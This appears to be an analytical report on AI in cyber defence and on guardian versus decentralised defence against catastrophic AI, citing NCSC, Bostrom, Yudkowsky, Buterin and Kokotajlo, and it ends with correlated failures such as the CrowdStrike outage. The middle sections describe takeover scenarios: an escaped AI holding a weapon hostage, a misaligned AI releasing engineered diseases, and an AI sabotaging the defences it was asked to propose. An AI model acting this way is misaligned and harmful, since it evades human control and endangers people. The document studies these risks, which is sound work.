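Companies fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Anthropic says that customers used its Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributes the faster pace largely to not having to coordinate with volunteers. Sending maintainers a proposed fix may also help. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs it has reported in 70 open-source codebases, with links to proposed fixes. Maintainers have accepted 466 fixes (23%), and another 213 are awaiting a decision. That rate is much higher than Glasswing's, though Trail of Bits counts its own results and includes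 less severe bugs.

The European Commission planned to launch a pilot campaign by the end of 2026 to patch critical open-source software faster using AI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*.

### Installing the fix

A published fix protects only those who install it, and it can increase the danger for everyone else. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. Defenders used to have some time to install the fix, because writing an exploit could take an experienced professional weeks or months. AI models can now do it in hours, according to *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

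Zorz (2026), in *EU cyber scores look healthy*, reports that 45% of the IT service providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to apply critical patches. AI can help them rank the updates and check for conflicts, but someone still has to schedule downtime and restore the system if an update fails.

Finding more flaws can also leave a slow organisation further behind in fixing them. Monthly disclosures of flaws doubled in 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Suppose a hospital's technicians can test and install 50 updates a month. They can keep up with 40 new updates a month, but if 80 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year. The technicians might still protect the hospital well if they could tell which 50 updates matter most each month, so AI that ranked flaws accurately could be more useful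 to them than AI that found new ones.

In October 2026, researchers disclosed weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. Some operators of government websites in Europe and elsewhere took their sites offline because they decided they could not install the fix before attackers arrived. This probably kept attackers out, but people who needed the sites could not use them.

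The backlog also has a rough deadline. ENISA (2026) wrote in July that open-weight models might match the then-current frontier models within 9 to 12 months, between April and July 2027. Anyone could then use such a model to search for the flaws that Glasswing has found but nobody has fixed.

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Alexander Martin (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malicious software reports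 back, so it can try one method after another without asking anyone. A defender often gets no such signal, since a quiet network may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked.

Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker may lose very little when an attack fails, but defenders work on live systems that the organisation needs, and a bad patch can cut off staff who work remotely. Chismon remarks that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that stops the same systems, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone." A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Heaton (2026) adds in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* that an AI product cannot free up a budget or get a firewall change approved when nobody knows what the change might break.

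Chismon's argument fits the results on software flaws well. When defenders look for flaws in a copy of a program, they have the attacker's advantages, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and a failed attempt disturbs nobody. AI has helped defenders most at this step. The work slows down as it gets closer to live systems and to people who have to take responsibility.

The argument is weaker for attackers who need to stay hidden. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year loses a great deal if an AI agent's mistake sets off an alarm, and a spy who sees no reaction learns as little from that as a defender who sees no alert. Defenders can also rehearse on a copy of their network, where mistakes do no harm, but a realistic copy is expensive and never quite matches the original. Chismon's asymmetry is therefore largest for criminals who attack many targets and can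 accept failing against most of them.

The NCSC offers five criteria for deciding what to automate: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies them, in their ordinary sense, to summarising a report on new threats and to changing a rule in a firewall, the system that controls which connections may enter or leave a network.

| Criterion | Summarising a threat report | Changing a firewall rule |
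|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much the action affects | The people who read the summary | Every connection that the rule covers |
| Impact: how much harm a mistake could do | An analyst may overlook a warning | Staff may lose a service, or an attacker may get in |
| Criticality: how important the affected system is | Low, because no system stops working | High if a hospital or power company needs the connection |
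| Predictability: how well people can foresee the result | Fairly good, and easy to check against the report | Poor in an old network that nobody fully understands |
| Reversibility: how easily people can undo a mistake | Easy, if the analyst reads the original in time | The old rule is easy to restore, but the lost hours are not |

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as writing summaries. However, the risk of a task depends on its details. Many organisations could safely let a machine block one unknown address for ten minutes, even though that is a firewall change. And if analysts stop reading the original reports, a summary that omits the one important attack may do more harm than a bad firewall rule, because nobody will report the mistake.

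### The plan for a Cyber Shield

The NCSC is also building the kind of defence that Chismon warns is not ready. In July 2026 it announced Cyber Shield, a national AI defence programme it is developing with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Futurescot reports. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, while "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time. The two would work together without necessarily needing human intervention, according to Peter Haigh's account in Computer Weekly. The NCSC expects attackers to carry out whole intrusions autonomously soon, which would leave human defenders less time to notice and respond, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

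NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the programme as covering detection, analysis and response. By the agency's criteria, these tasks should not all be fully automated at the same time. Agents can detect and analyse threats without changing the systems they monitor, so a person can check their conclusions before anyone acts, but agents that respond may have to change a live system before anyone has checked. Chismon's advice implies the same order, with low-risk help for human analysts now and autonomous action only after more research. He concedes that making autonomous defensive actions safe is an unsolved problem. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it, and he tells organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" in the meantime.

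Response is also where Cyber Shield could create the most dependence. Glasswing partners who lost access in June 2026 kept the fixes they had already installed, but a network that relied on blue agents to stop intruders in real time would lose that protection as soon as it lost access to them. The agents are meant to protect government networks and critical national infrastructure, so many essential services could lose protection at the same time.

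### Whether attacks have risen

If AI helps attackers more than defenders, successful attacks should have increased since Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In late September, Alexander Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

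Some later evidence is more worrying. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported ENISA's warning in November that the time before vulnerabilities are exploited is shrinking. In December Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack had disabled some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days, though one such attack does not establish a trend.

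The only figures that suggest a large increase in attacks come from *Fight fire with fire*, a commentary on open-source AI in European security. It attributes to ENISA a count of 1,317 incidents in the EU in the first three quarters of 2025 and 1,974 in the first half of 2026, so the quarterly average more than doubled, from 439 to 987. But half of the 2026 period came before Glasswing began, an "incident" can be a technical failure rather than an attack, and the count would also rise if more organisations reported their incidents. The figures are too weak to show that AI has increased attacks, though they are a reason not to rely too much on the reports that show no large increase.

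The experts Reuters interviewed in October agreed that defenders have less time but disagreed about what will happen next. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, expects about two years in which each week seems to bring a new catastrophe. Stenberg thinks that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. The PHP case has not settled the matter. Amazon, Cloudflare and the security company Hunt.io all saw aggressive attempts to exploit the weaknesses, but this does not show that any of the attempts succeeded.

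Even an absence of new attacks would not prove that AI defence works. The fixes may have closed the holes in time, but criminals may also still lack good enough models, or intruders may already be inside unnoticed. Measuring *e* would require comparing the losses of similar organisations with and without AI defenders. Anthropic's update includes one direct case of a crime prevented. A criminal had broken into a bank customer's email account and made spoof phone calls, and Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

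Finding and fixing a flaw closes one way into a system. This matters because flaws in internet-facing software are the most damaging way into EU institutions, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. But attackers have other ways in. When AI models broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them used basic methods that repairing software would not have stopped, such as reusing exposed passwords.

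A rough calculation illustrates how much protection fixing flaws gives. If Anthropic's early rate holds, about 900 of 1,000 suspected flaws are real. If maintainers fix a tenth of those and attackers would have used 1% of the flaws, the 90 fixes block about one route of attack, and only for organisations that install them in time. Fixing all 900 would block about nine, with no need to find more flaws.

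Averages like these can mislead, because one flaw may matter more than hundreds of others. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. Fixing this flaw may have prevented more harm than most of the other fixes combined, but only on devices whose owners or makers have installed the update.

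## One guardian system or many separate defenders

A defence against an engineered pandemic or an AI that seizes power has to work the first time, because either event might leave nobody able to repair the damage. A bank that misses a software flaw, by contrast, may lose money but can usually recover. Researchers disagree about who should run the defence against these larger threats. Some think the world needs a guardian, either one very capable AI or the state or company that controls it, to stop everyone else from building or using a dangerous AI. Others prefer many separate defenders, with countries, companies and individuals running their own protection and nobody controlling all of it.

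A single guardian system makes everyone dependent on it by design, because it works by being the only protection that matters. Relying on many separate defenders can create dependence too, but a society that loses one protection may still have others, and some of the technologies involved contain no AI.

### The case for a guardian

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would fail, because curious students would work out what the ban was hiding and scientists abroad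 would rediscover the method. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom attributes this difficulty to luck.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, or reliably cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but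 thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

Ordinary policing would not be enough against a black ball that individuals could use. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight, which might be too many.

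Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can send a drone or a police unit. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. The scheme also needs strong global governance, because a single state that refused to join could shelter someone building a weapon. In Bostrom's argument, one superpower able to impose the scheme in an emergency would be enough. He says governments would have to build the system in advance, because the warning might come only hours or days before an attack.

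This argument is about what would be necessary, and Bostrom says he leaves out most of the case against it. Even so, it explains why people who dislike surveillance might accept a guardian, since they need only believe that the alternative is worse.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a shorter argument for a guardian in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Chips for AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. He argues that the big developers would only gain time by holding back, and that building a weak, harmless AI would not help because somebody else would build a strong one. He concludes that while only one or a few developers have an AI this powerful, one of them must use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an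 AI that destroys the world.

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI. He does not advocate this and uses it only to indicate how much power such an act would take. He thinks no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. An AI that posted scientifically literate arguments on social media would be safe enough, but it would not stop a rival laboratory six months later. An AI that could hunt down chips worldwide would be powerful enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares running one to running a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safety features keep working.

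In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the world needs a pivotal act, but he offers no plan for one because he thinks nobody knows how to carry it out safely. He would settle for an AI that did so with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, and he thinks current methods are not on course to deliver even that. Although a single act sounds less oppressive than permanent surveillance, somebody would have to keep factories from making new chips after the old ones burned, which would require something like Bostrom's guardian.

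Steven Byrnes's essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* addresses the same problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Seth Herd recommends the essay in a comment on otto.barten and Martin's *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) because it discusses nuclear weapons, which Herd considers the biggest risk, in some depth. Nuclear weapons are a difficult problem for many separate defenders, since a town or a company cannot secure a nuclear state's arsenal. Herd concludes that only two strategies are likely to work in the long run: keeping AGI out of most hands, or a takeover by someone benevolent.

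### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, set out a different programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which he calls d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, as Unchained reported. Buterin wants to speed up the development of technologies that make people harder to attack and that don't need a central authority to run them.

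In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) lists the programme's areas as biological, physical, cyber and information defence, plus neurotechnology. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. He also mentions government identity schemes that use cryptographic proofs to let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing everything else. Much of this, such as cleaner air, creates no dependence on AI.

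Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, so he and Buterin largely agree about what to build first. They disagree about how much this will achieve. Bostrom warns that if destruction still has the advantage once technology is fully mature, building protection first will only delay the danger. Buterin expects defence to win in at least some areas, above all in cyber security.

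Buterin distrusts a central protector partly because he fears tyranny. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. But he said that giving one organisation all the power to prevent it would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape".

Vitalik Buterin added an argument about safety in a July 2025 essay, which Daniel Kokotajlo reposted with objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin argues that a dominant AI would remove the countermeasures people would need if it turned out to be misaligned. He adds that a capable AI could take over a top-down defence system and use it to attack. He also expects politicians to tie any dominant AI closely to the military, which would make it harder to keep safe. He says defenders should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves"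 less.

Kokotajlo would also prefer to make potential victims harder to harm, but he doubts that this is always possible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because people can't wear body armour all the time. He thinks the choice has to depend on the threat, and that for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), the most powerful systems at any given time have to be safe.

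Buterin's programme is not fully decentralised either. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports his proposal for a global "soft pause", a mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%, and somebody would have to decide when to use it. He also favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for armed forces, which he regards as the main source of risk.

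### Four domains and one opening

A guardian tries to stop the attacker at the source. Spread defence lets dangerous AI exist and has to hold wherever it attacks. Suppose that an attacker can go after computer networks, public health, physical infrastructure or public opinion, and that the defenders of each domain have a 0.95 chance of holding out for a year. The chance that all four hold is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

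Each group of defenders does well, yet there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one fails in a given year. Over five years, the chance of no failure falls to about 36%. To restore a 95% chance that all four domains hold for a year, each would need about a 98.7% chance of holding.

These numbers are invented, and multiplying them is correct only if a breach in one domain doesn't change the chance of a breach in another. If a single cause always broke all four together, the chance that all four hold would be 0.95. If no two ever failed in the same year, it would be 0.80. Shared causes can therefore make a year without any breach more likely, but when a breach does come, all four domains fail together.

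Whether one breach is fatal matters more. otto.barten and Martin warn that if winning in one domain is enough for a takeover, an attacker who wins there defeats the entire defence. They give the example of an AI that escapes from training and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It then fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. But many breaches would not be enough for a takeover on their own. If an attacker needs to win in two domains rather than one, the chance of disaster in the four-domain example falls from about 18.5% a year to 1.4%.

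Several imperfect layers within each domain would also help. If a domain has two independent layers, each with a 0.95 chance of holding, its chance of holding is 0.9975, and the chance that all four domains hold is about 0.99. That improvement depends on the layers failing independently, which is doubtful if they run on similar AI models. An intelligent attacker will also look for the weakest domain, so a high average across domains offers little protection.

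A defensive AI has to obey the law, while a hostile one can spread to hacked servers and hire people with stolen money, as otto.barten and Martin point out. An AI that worked for the police could act only on its own state's territory, and only once the attacker had broken a law. But lawful defenders may have more money, more staff and the public's trust. The two writers conclude that the balance between attackers and defenders remains uncertain, and that a world with many powerful AIs could face an existential threat even if developers solved alignment, because some owners may want their AI to take over.

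A single guardian has a higher chance of success than separate defenders (0.95 compared with 0.81), but its failures are worse. If it breaks down, everyone is unprotected, and if it turns on the people it protects, they have no way to stop it. Bostrom himself describes a world government as a possible single point of failure. A harmful ideology or interest group might capture it and never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. If the chance of capture were only 1% a year, it would reach about 39% over 50 years, and the capture might be irreversible. The separate defenders' 18.5% chance of a breach is far higher in any one year, but where a breach is survivable, they can repair the damage and learn from it.

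### Relying on the leader for protection from the leader

A guardian could also emerge without anyone choosing one. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence accepts that society will need AI to protect it from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Relying on AI in this way may be tolerable while several companies have similar AI, since a customer who distrusts one can ask another to check its work. At the time of the post, the leading companies were within a few months of one another.

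A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI begins to speed up AI research. Buterin explained in the interview with 80,000 Hours that a leader keeps the same proportional advantage if every developer's AI grows exponentially at the same rate, but the advantage widens if that rate rises. For example, suppose a leader is six months ahead on some measure of capability. If the measure doubles every year, the leader's AI scores about 1.4 times as high as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's score 64 times as high.

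At that point, other companies' AI and ordinary institutions might be useless against the leader's AI. The Planned Obsolescence post suggests that if the leader were Anthropic, everyone might have to rely on Claude for protection from Claude. The police and the army would depend on one company. If that company had trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the AI defending the state would in effect be a double agent. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military. All of this could happen without misalignment, with the AI doing exactly what the company wanted.

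The argument depends on a rapid feedback loop, which may not occur or may hit limits that slow the leader down. But it describes a guardian that nobody has authorised, which is worse than Bostrom's world government or a company that performs a pivotal act under public supervision. The obvious remedy is to keep several companies about equally advanced. The post gives two reasons to doubt this remedy. It is hard to arrange, and a closer race leaves each company less time for safety work. Independent checks on the companies might help, but a check that relied on the leader's own AI would recreate the original problem.

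### Whether a superintelligence would defeat spread defence too

Buterin and Kokotajlo argue about AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain has an AI that becomes superintelligent. In the darker ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 quietly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray.

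Buterin accepts superintelligence for the sake of argument, then asks why only the attacker benefits from it. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, filters and germicidal lamps. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. A disease that passes from each patient to 15 others would then pass to fewer than one on average, and an outbreak would die out. These rough guesses assume that almost everyone has the equipment.

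Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If defenders also have AI that finds bugs or proves code correct, developers can remove the flaws before they release their software. A person facing a super-persuader should have their own AI analyst, slightly weaker than the persuader, that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Buterin also argues that defenders don't need to win completely, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might never attack if it thought the attack could partly fail.

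Kokotajlo replies that in his scenario nobody is left to build these defences. The first superintelligent systems are all misaligned, and their makers use their lead to absorb rivals or drive them out of business. The filters and the loyal analysts would have to come from the same AI that is planning the attack, and it would sabotage any that got in its way. Defences that prevented a sudden massacre might also not be enough to win a war. France, for example, could secure its power grid and still lose to an army of robots made in the United States and China.

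In the comments under the essay, Tom Davidson points out that sabotage is risky for the AI. A company could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the AI missed an excellent idea, its developers would have a reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubts that the employees would agree on what the omission meant. He says the public cannot agree today on whether OpenAI's choices about its own governance are reasonable or sinister. Lukas Finnveden objects that pressure from a united company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo concedes this, but he expects the company's leaders to trust their AI.

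Davidson's test therefore works best in companies that already have doubts. It has to happen early, and it needs human experts who can still recognise a good defence without asking the AI.

Kokotajlo fears that defenders with a safe AI would lose if they were six months behind. Davidson thinks a six-month lag may be fine, because an attacker would need years to build factories and robots. That seems right for robot armies, but not for an attack that uses existing computers or laboratories. Finnveden warns that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and divide the spoils, so having more than one AI does not by itself protect people.

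Buterin already concedes much of this in his essay. His biological defences work only if local authorities outside Consensus-1's control run physical security, Consensus-1 cannot hack them all at once, and it has not persuaded people that they need no protection. He writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. So he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether anyone can stop a superintelligence from becoming unchallenged, and less about what it could do once it was. Buterin wants to slow AI down and spread the technology more widely. He admits that his arguments are speculative and that they grow stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. Kokotajlo agrees that more time would help defenders, and he does not want a single dominant AI either. He wants governments to control AGI development jointly, through a body that would be a hegemon only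 in the sense that the UN Security Council is one.

### When each design is the less dangerous

Relying on many separate defenders is less dangerous when no developer is far ahead, when society can survive a breach in one domain, and when there is time to install protection before the worst attacks. It also needs protection that costs little compared with the attack. Clean indoor air might meet that condition against many airborne diseases, but nothing comparable exists against a nuclear warhead.

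A single guardian is the less dangerous option if a small group could cause irreparable harm, no affordable defence exists, and restrictions on materials or knowledge have failed. Even then, people would need to be able to check the guardian's aims, and to correct or replace it if those aims changed. This would be very hard, because an AI strong enough to stop every state and company could probably also stop the people who came to replace it. Until someone can show that these safeguards work, many separate defenders are the better choice in most cases, even with odds like 0.81.

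If one developer has a large lead and nobody can tell whether its AI is safe, neither a single guardian system nor many separate defenders would offer much protection. The rivals are too weak to defend against the leader's AI, and the only available guardian is that same AI. The useful measures come earlier, while governments can still slow the leader down and outsiders can still understand what it is building.

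Governments can also use a guardian for one narrow technology and rely on many separate defenders for the rest. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. If one of these companies abused its position, courts and police could still deal with it. It would be much more dangerous to entrust anyone with a switch that could turn off 90–99% of the world's computing power.

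## When many defences share one weakness

Separate defenders give much less protection than their number suggests if one cause can defeat them all. The best-documented failure of this kind was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects company computers from intruders, and Windows machines around the world crashed. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals could not keep appointments and 911 emergency centres stopped working, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. This small share caused wide disruption because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

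### How a security product disabled the machines it protected

Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, looks for attacks partly by comparing the machine's activity with patterns that CrowdStrike sends it. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed for five months because the 21st field accepted anything in the tests and the first updates, so the sensor never looked for a 21st value. On 19 July a new pattern required something specific in that field. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

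CrowdStrike had a program that checked each file before release, but it too wrongly assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it didn't catch the mistake.

AI did not cause the crash. CrowdStrike delivers Falcon's machine-learning models with new versions of the sensor. It releases these versions in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). CrowdStrike sent the faulty file through a faster channel, meant for reacting to new attacks, without a staged rollout. The outage is therefore not evidence that AI models are unreliable, but it is relevant because AI defenders can have the same features that made this fault so damaging.

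A security product has to be installed widely, since an intruder may need only one unprotected machine. It also needs deep access, so parts of Falcon run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They can watch other programs and block harmful ones from there, but a fault there can crash the whole machine. Because one company updates every copy, a faulty update can reach millions of machines before anyone understands why the first ones crashed.

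CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone still had to repair each crashed machine by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

Tully and colleagues had been scanning the internet-facing systems of US hospitals to detect ransomware attacks, so they could see the outage as it happened. They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly concerned patients; these included health records, scans and fetal monitors. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. Scans from outside cannot detect whether doctors and nurses found ways around the problem, so the study measures how far the outage reached but not how many patients it harmed.

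A staged rollout would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. But the other 99% would have gone without the new protection for that hour. Such a delay matters little when attacks spread slowly, but it matters more when AI agents can attack thousands of networks at once. Faster attackers therefore give security companies a stronger reason to risk updating every machine at once, as CrowdStrike did.

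When a developer changes a hosted language model, the companies that use it don't have to install an update. Every product built on the model can change at the same moment, unless its maker has stayed on an older version. A bad change may also be harder to notice. CrowdStrike could find its mistake quickly because crashed computers are obvious, whereas a model that no longer recognises one kind of attack raises no alarm when that attack occurs.

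### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose that *n* defenders each miss an attack with probability *p*, and that a share *β* (beta) of those misses has a cause common to all the defenders. The probability that they all miss the same attack is about:

*β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)ⁿ

The first part, *β* × *p*, is the chance that the common cause defeats all the defenders at once. The rest is the chance that they all miss the attack for separate reasons. Engineers use similar calculations to judge how much backup equipment adds to the safety of nuclear power stations.

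If three defenders each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three miss about one attack in 8,000. If instead 30% of each defender's misses have a shared cause that makes all three fail together, they all miss about one in 66.

| Number of defenders, each missing 5% | Independent (*β* = 0) | *β* = 0.05 | *β* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 62 |
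| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 384 | 1 in 66 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 399 | 1 in 67 |

With *β* at 0.3, a third or fourth defender adds almost no protection, because 1.5% of attacks get past them all, however many there are. Three defenders are still better than one, but a buyer who assumed they fail independently would suffer about 120 times as many successful attacks as expected.

The formula assumes that attacks arrive at random. Real attackers can often buy the same products, test attacks in private and use only the ones that work. If one attack in 66 gets past all three defenders, an attacker who tries 66 different ones has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. The attacker can then use it against every organisation with the same three products until somebody notices.

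### Evidence that separate systems err together

The value of 0.3 is invented, but there is good evidence that *β* is rarely zero. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two US universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that read radar data for a simplified missile defence system and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

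Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of them. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 126 tests, given how often each program failed. Different programmers had made similar mistakes, often in the same difficult parts of the problem.

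Redundancy still helped. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a majority vote among three programs would on average have failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the errors had been independent, it would have failed more than 600 times less often.

Language models may have more in common than the students' programs did, since developers train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models also had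 highly correlated errors, even across companies.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so Goel and colleagues devised a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This is a risk for companies that use one AI to check another's work, because the checker may accept mistakes it would have made itself.

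None of this research measured defence against attacks, and missing an intruder is different from choosing a wrong answer in an exam. Even if models' mistakes become more similar, joint failures may not increase, because better models make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose that better models reduce *p* from 5% to 1%, while *β* rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of attacks that all three defenders miss then falls from 1.5% to about 0.6%. The buyer is safer with the better models, although adding a second or third one reduces the risk by less than before.

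The shared weakness can also lie outside the AI. In November 2026 Microsoft 365, which many organisations use for email and documents, failed worldwide. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced the failure to a months-old Windows defect and to problems during recovery, and that the outage raised concerns about the delivery of critical security alerts. A company that buys detectors from three makers could miss the warnings from all three if they are sent through the same email service and that service fails.

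### Backups that cause accidents

Redundancy can make a system less safe, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites. An extra safeguard can itself cause an accident. People may neglect a duty because they assume somebody else is doing it, and an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a backup that could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar station went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. None of its bombs caused a nuclear explosion,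 but if one had, commanders could have lost contact with the station and the bomber at the same moment, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

Security products with deep access create a milder version of this problem. Suppose a hospital runs three of them, each with a 1% chance every year of crashing its computers. The chance that at least one causes a crash is almost 3% a year. With *β* at 0.3, adding the third product cut the joint misses only from about 1 in 62 to 1 in 66. It also raised the yearly risk of a crash by about half, so the hospital might well be safer with two products.

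Sagan's point about neglect applies to people who work with AI systems. An analyst who knows that two AI systems have already cleared a file may barely look at it. If the two systems tend to miss the same things, the analyst is the only independent check.

### How one failure spreads to other services

A shared weakness does more harm when the services that fail also depend on one another. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that electricity and communications often act as hubs from which failures spread, so an AI failure in either can reach far beyond where it began. Hospitals need both, and so do the engineers repairing the power grid.

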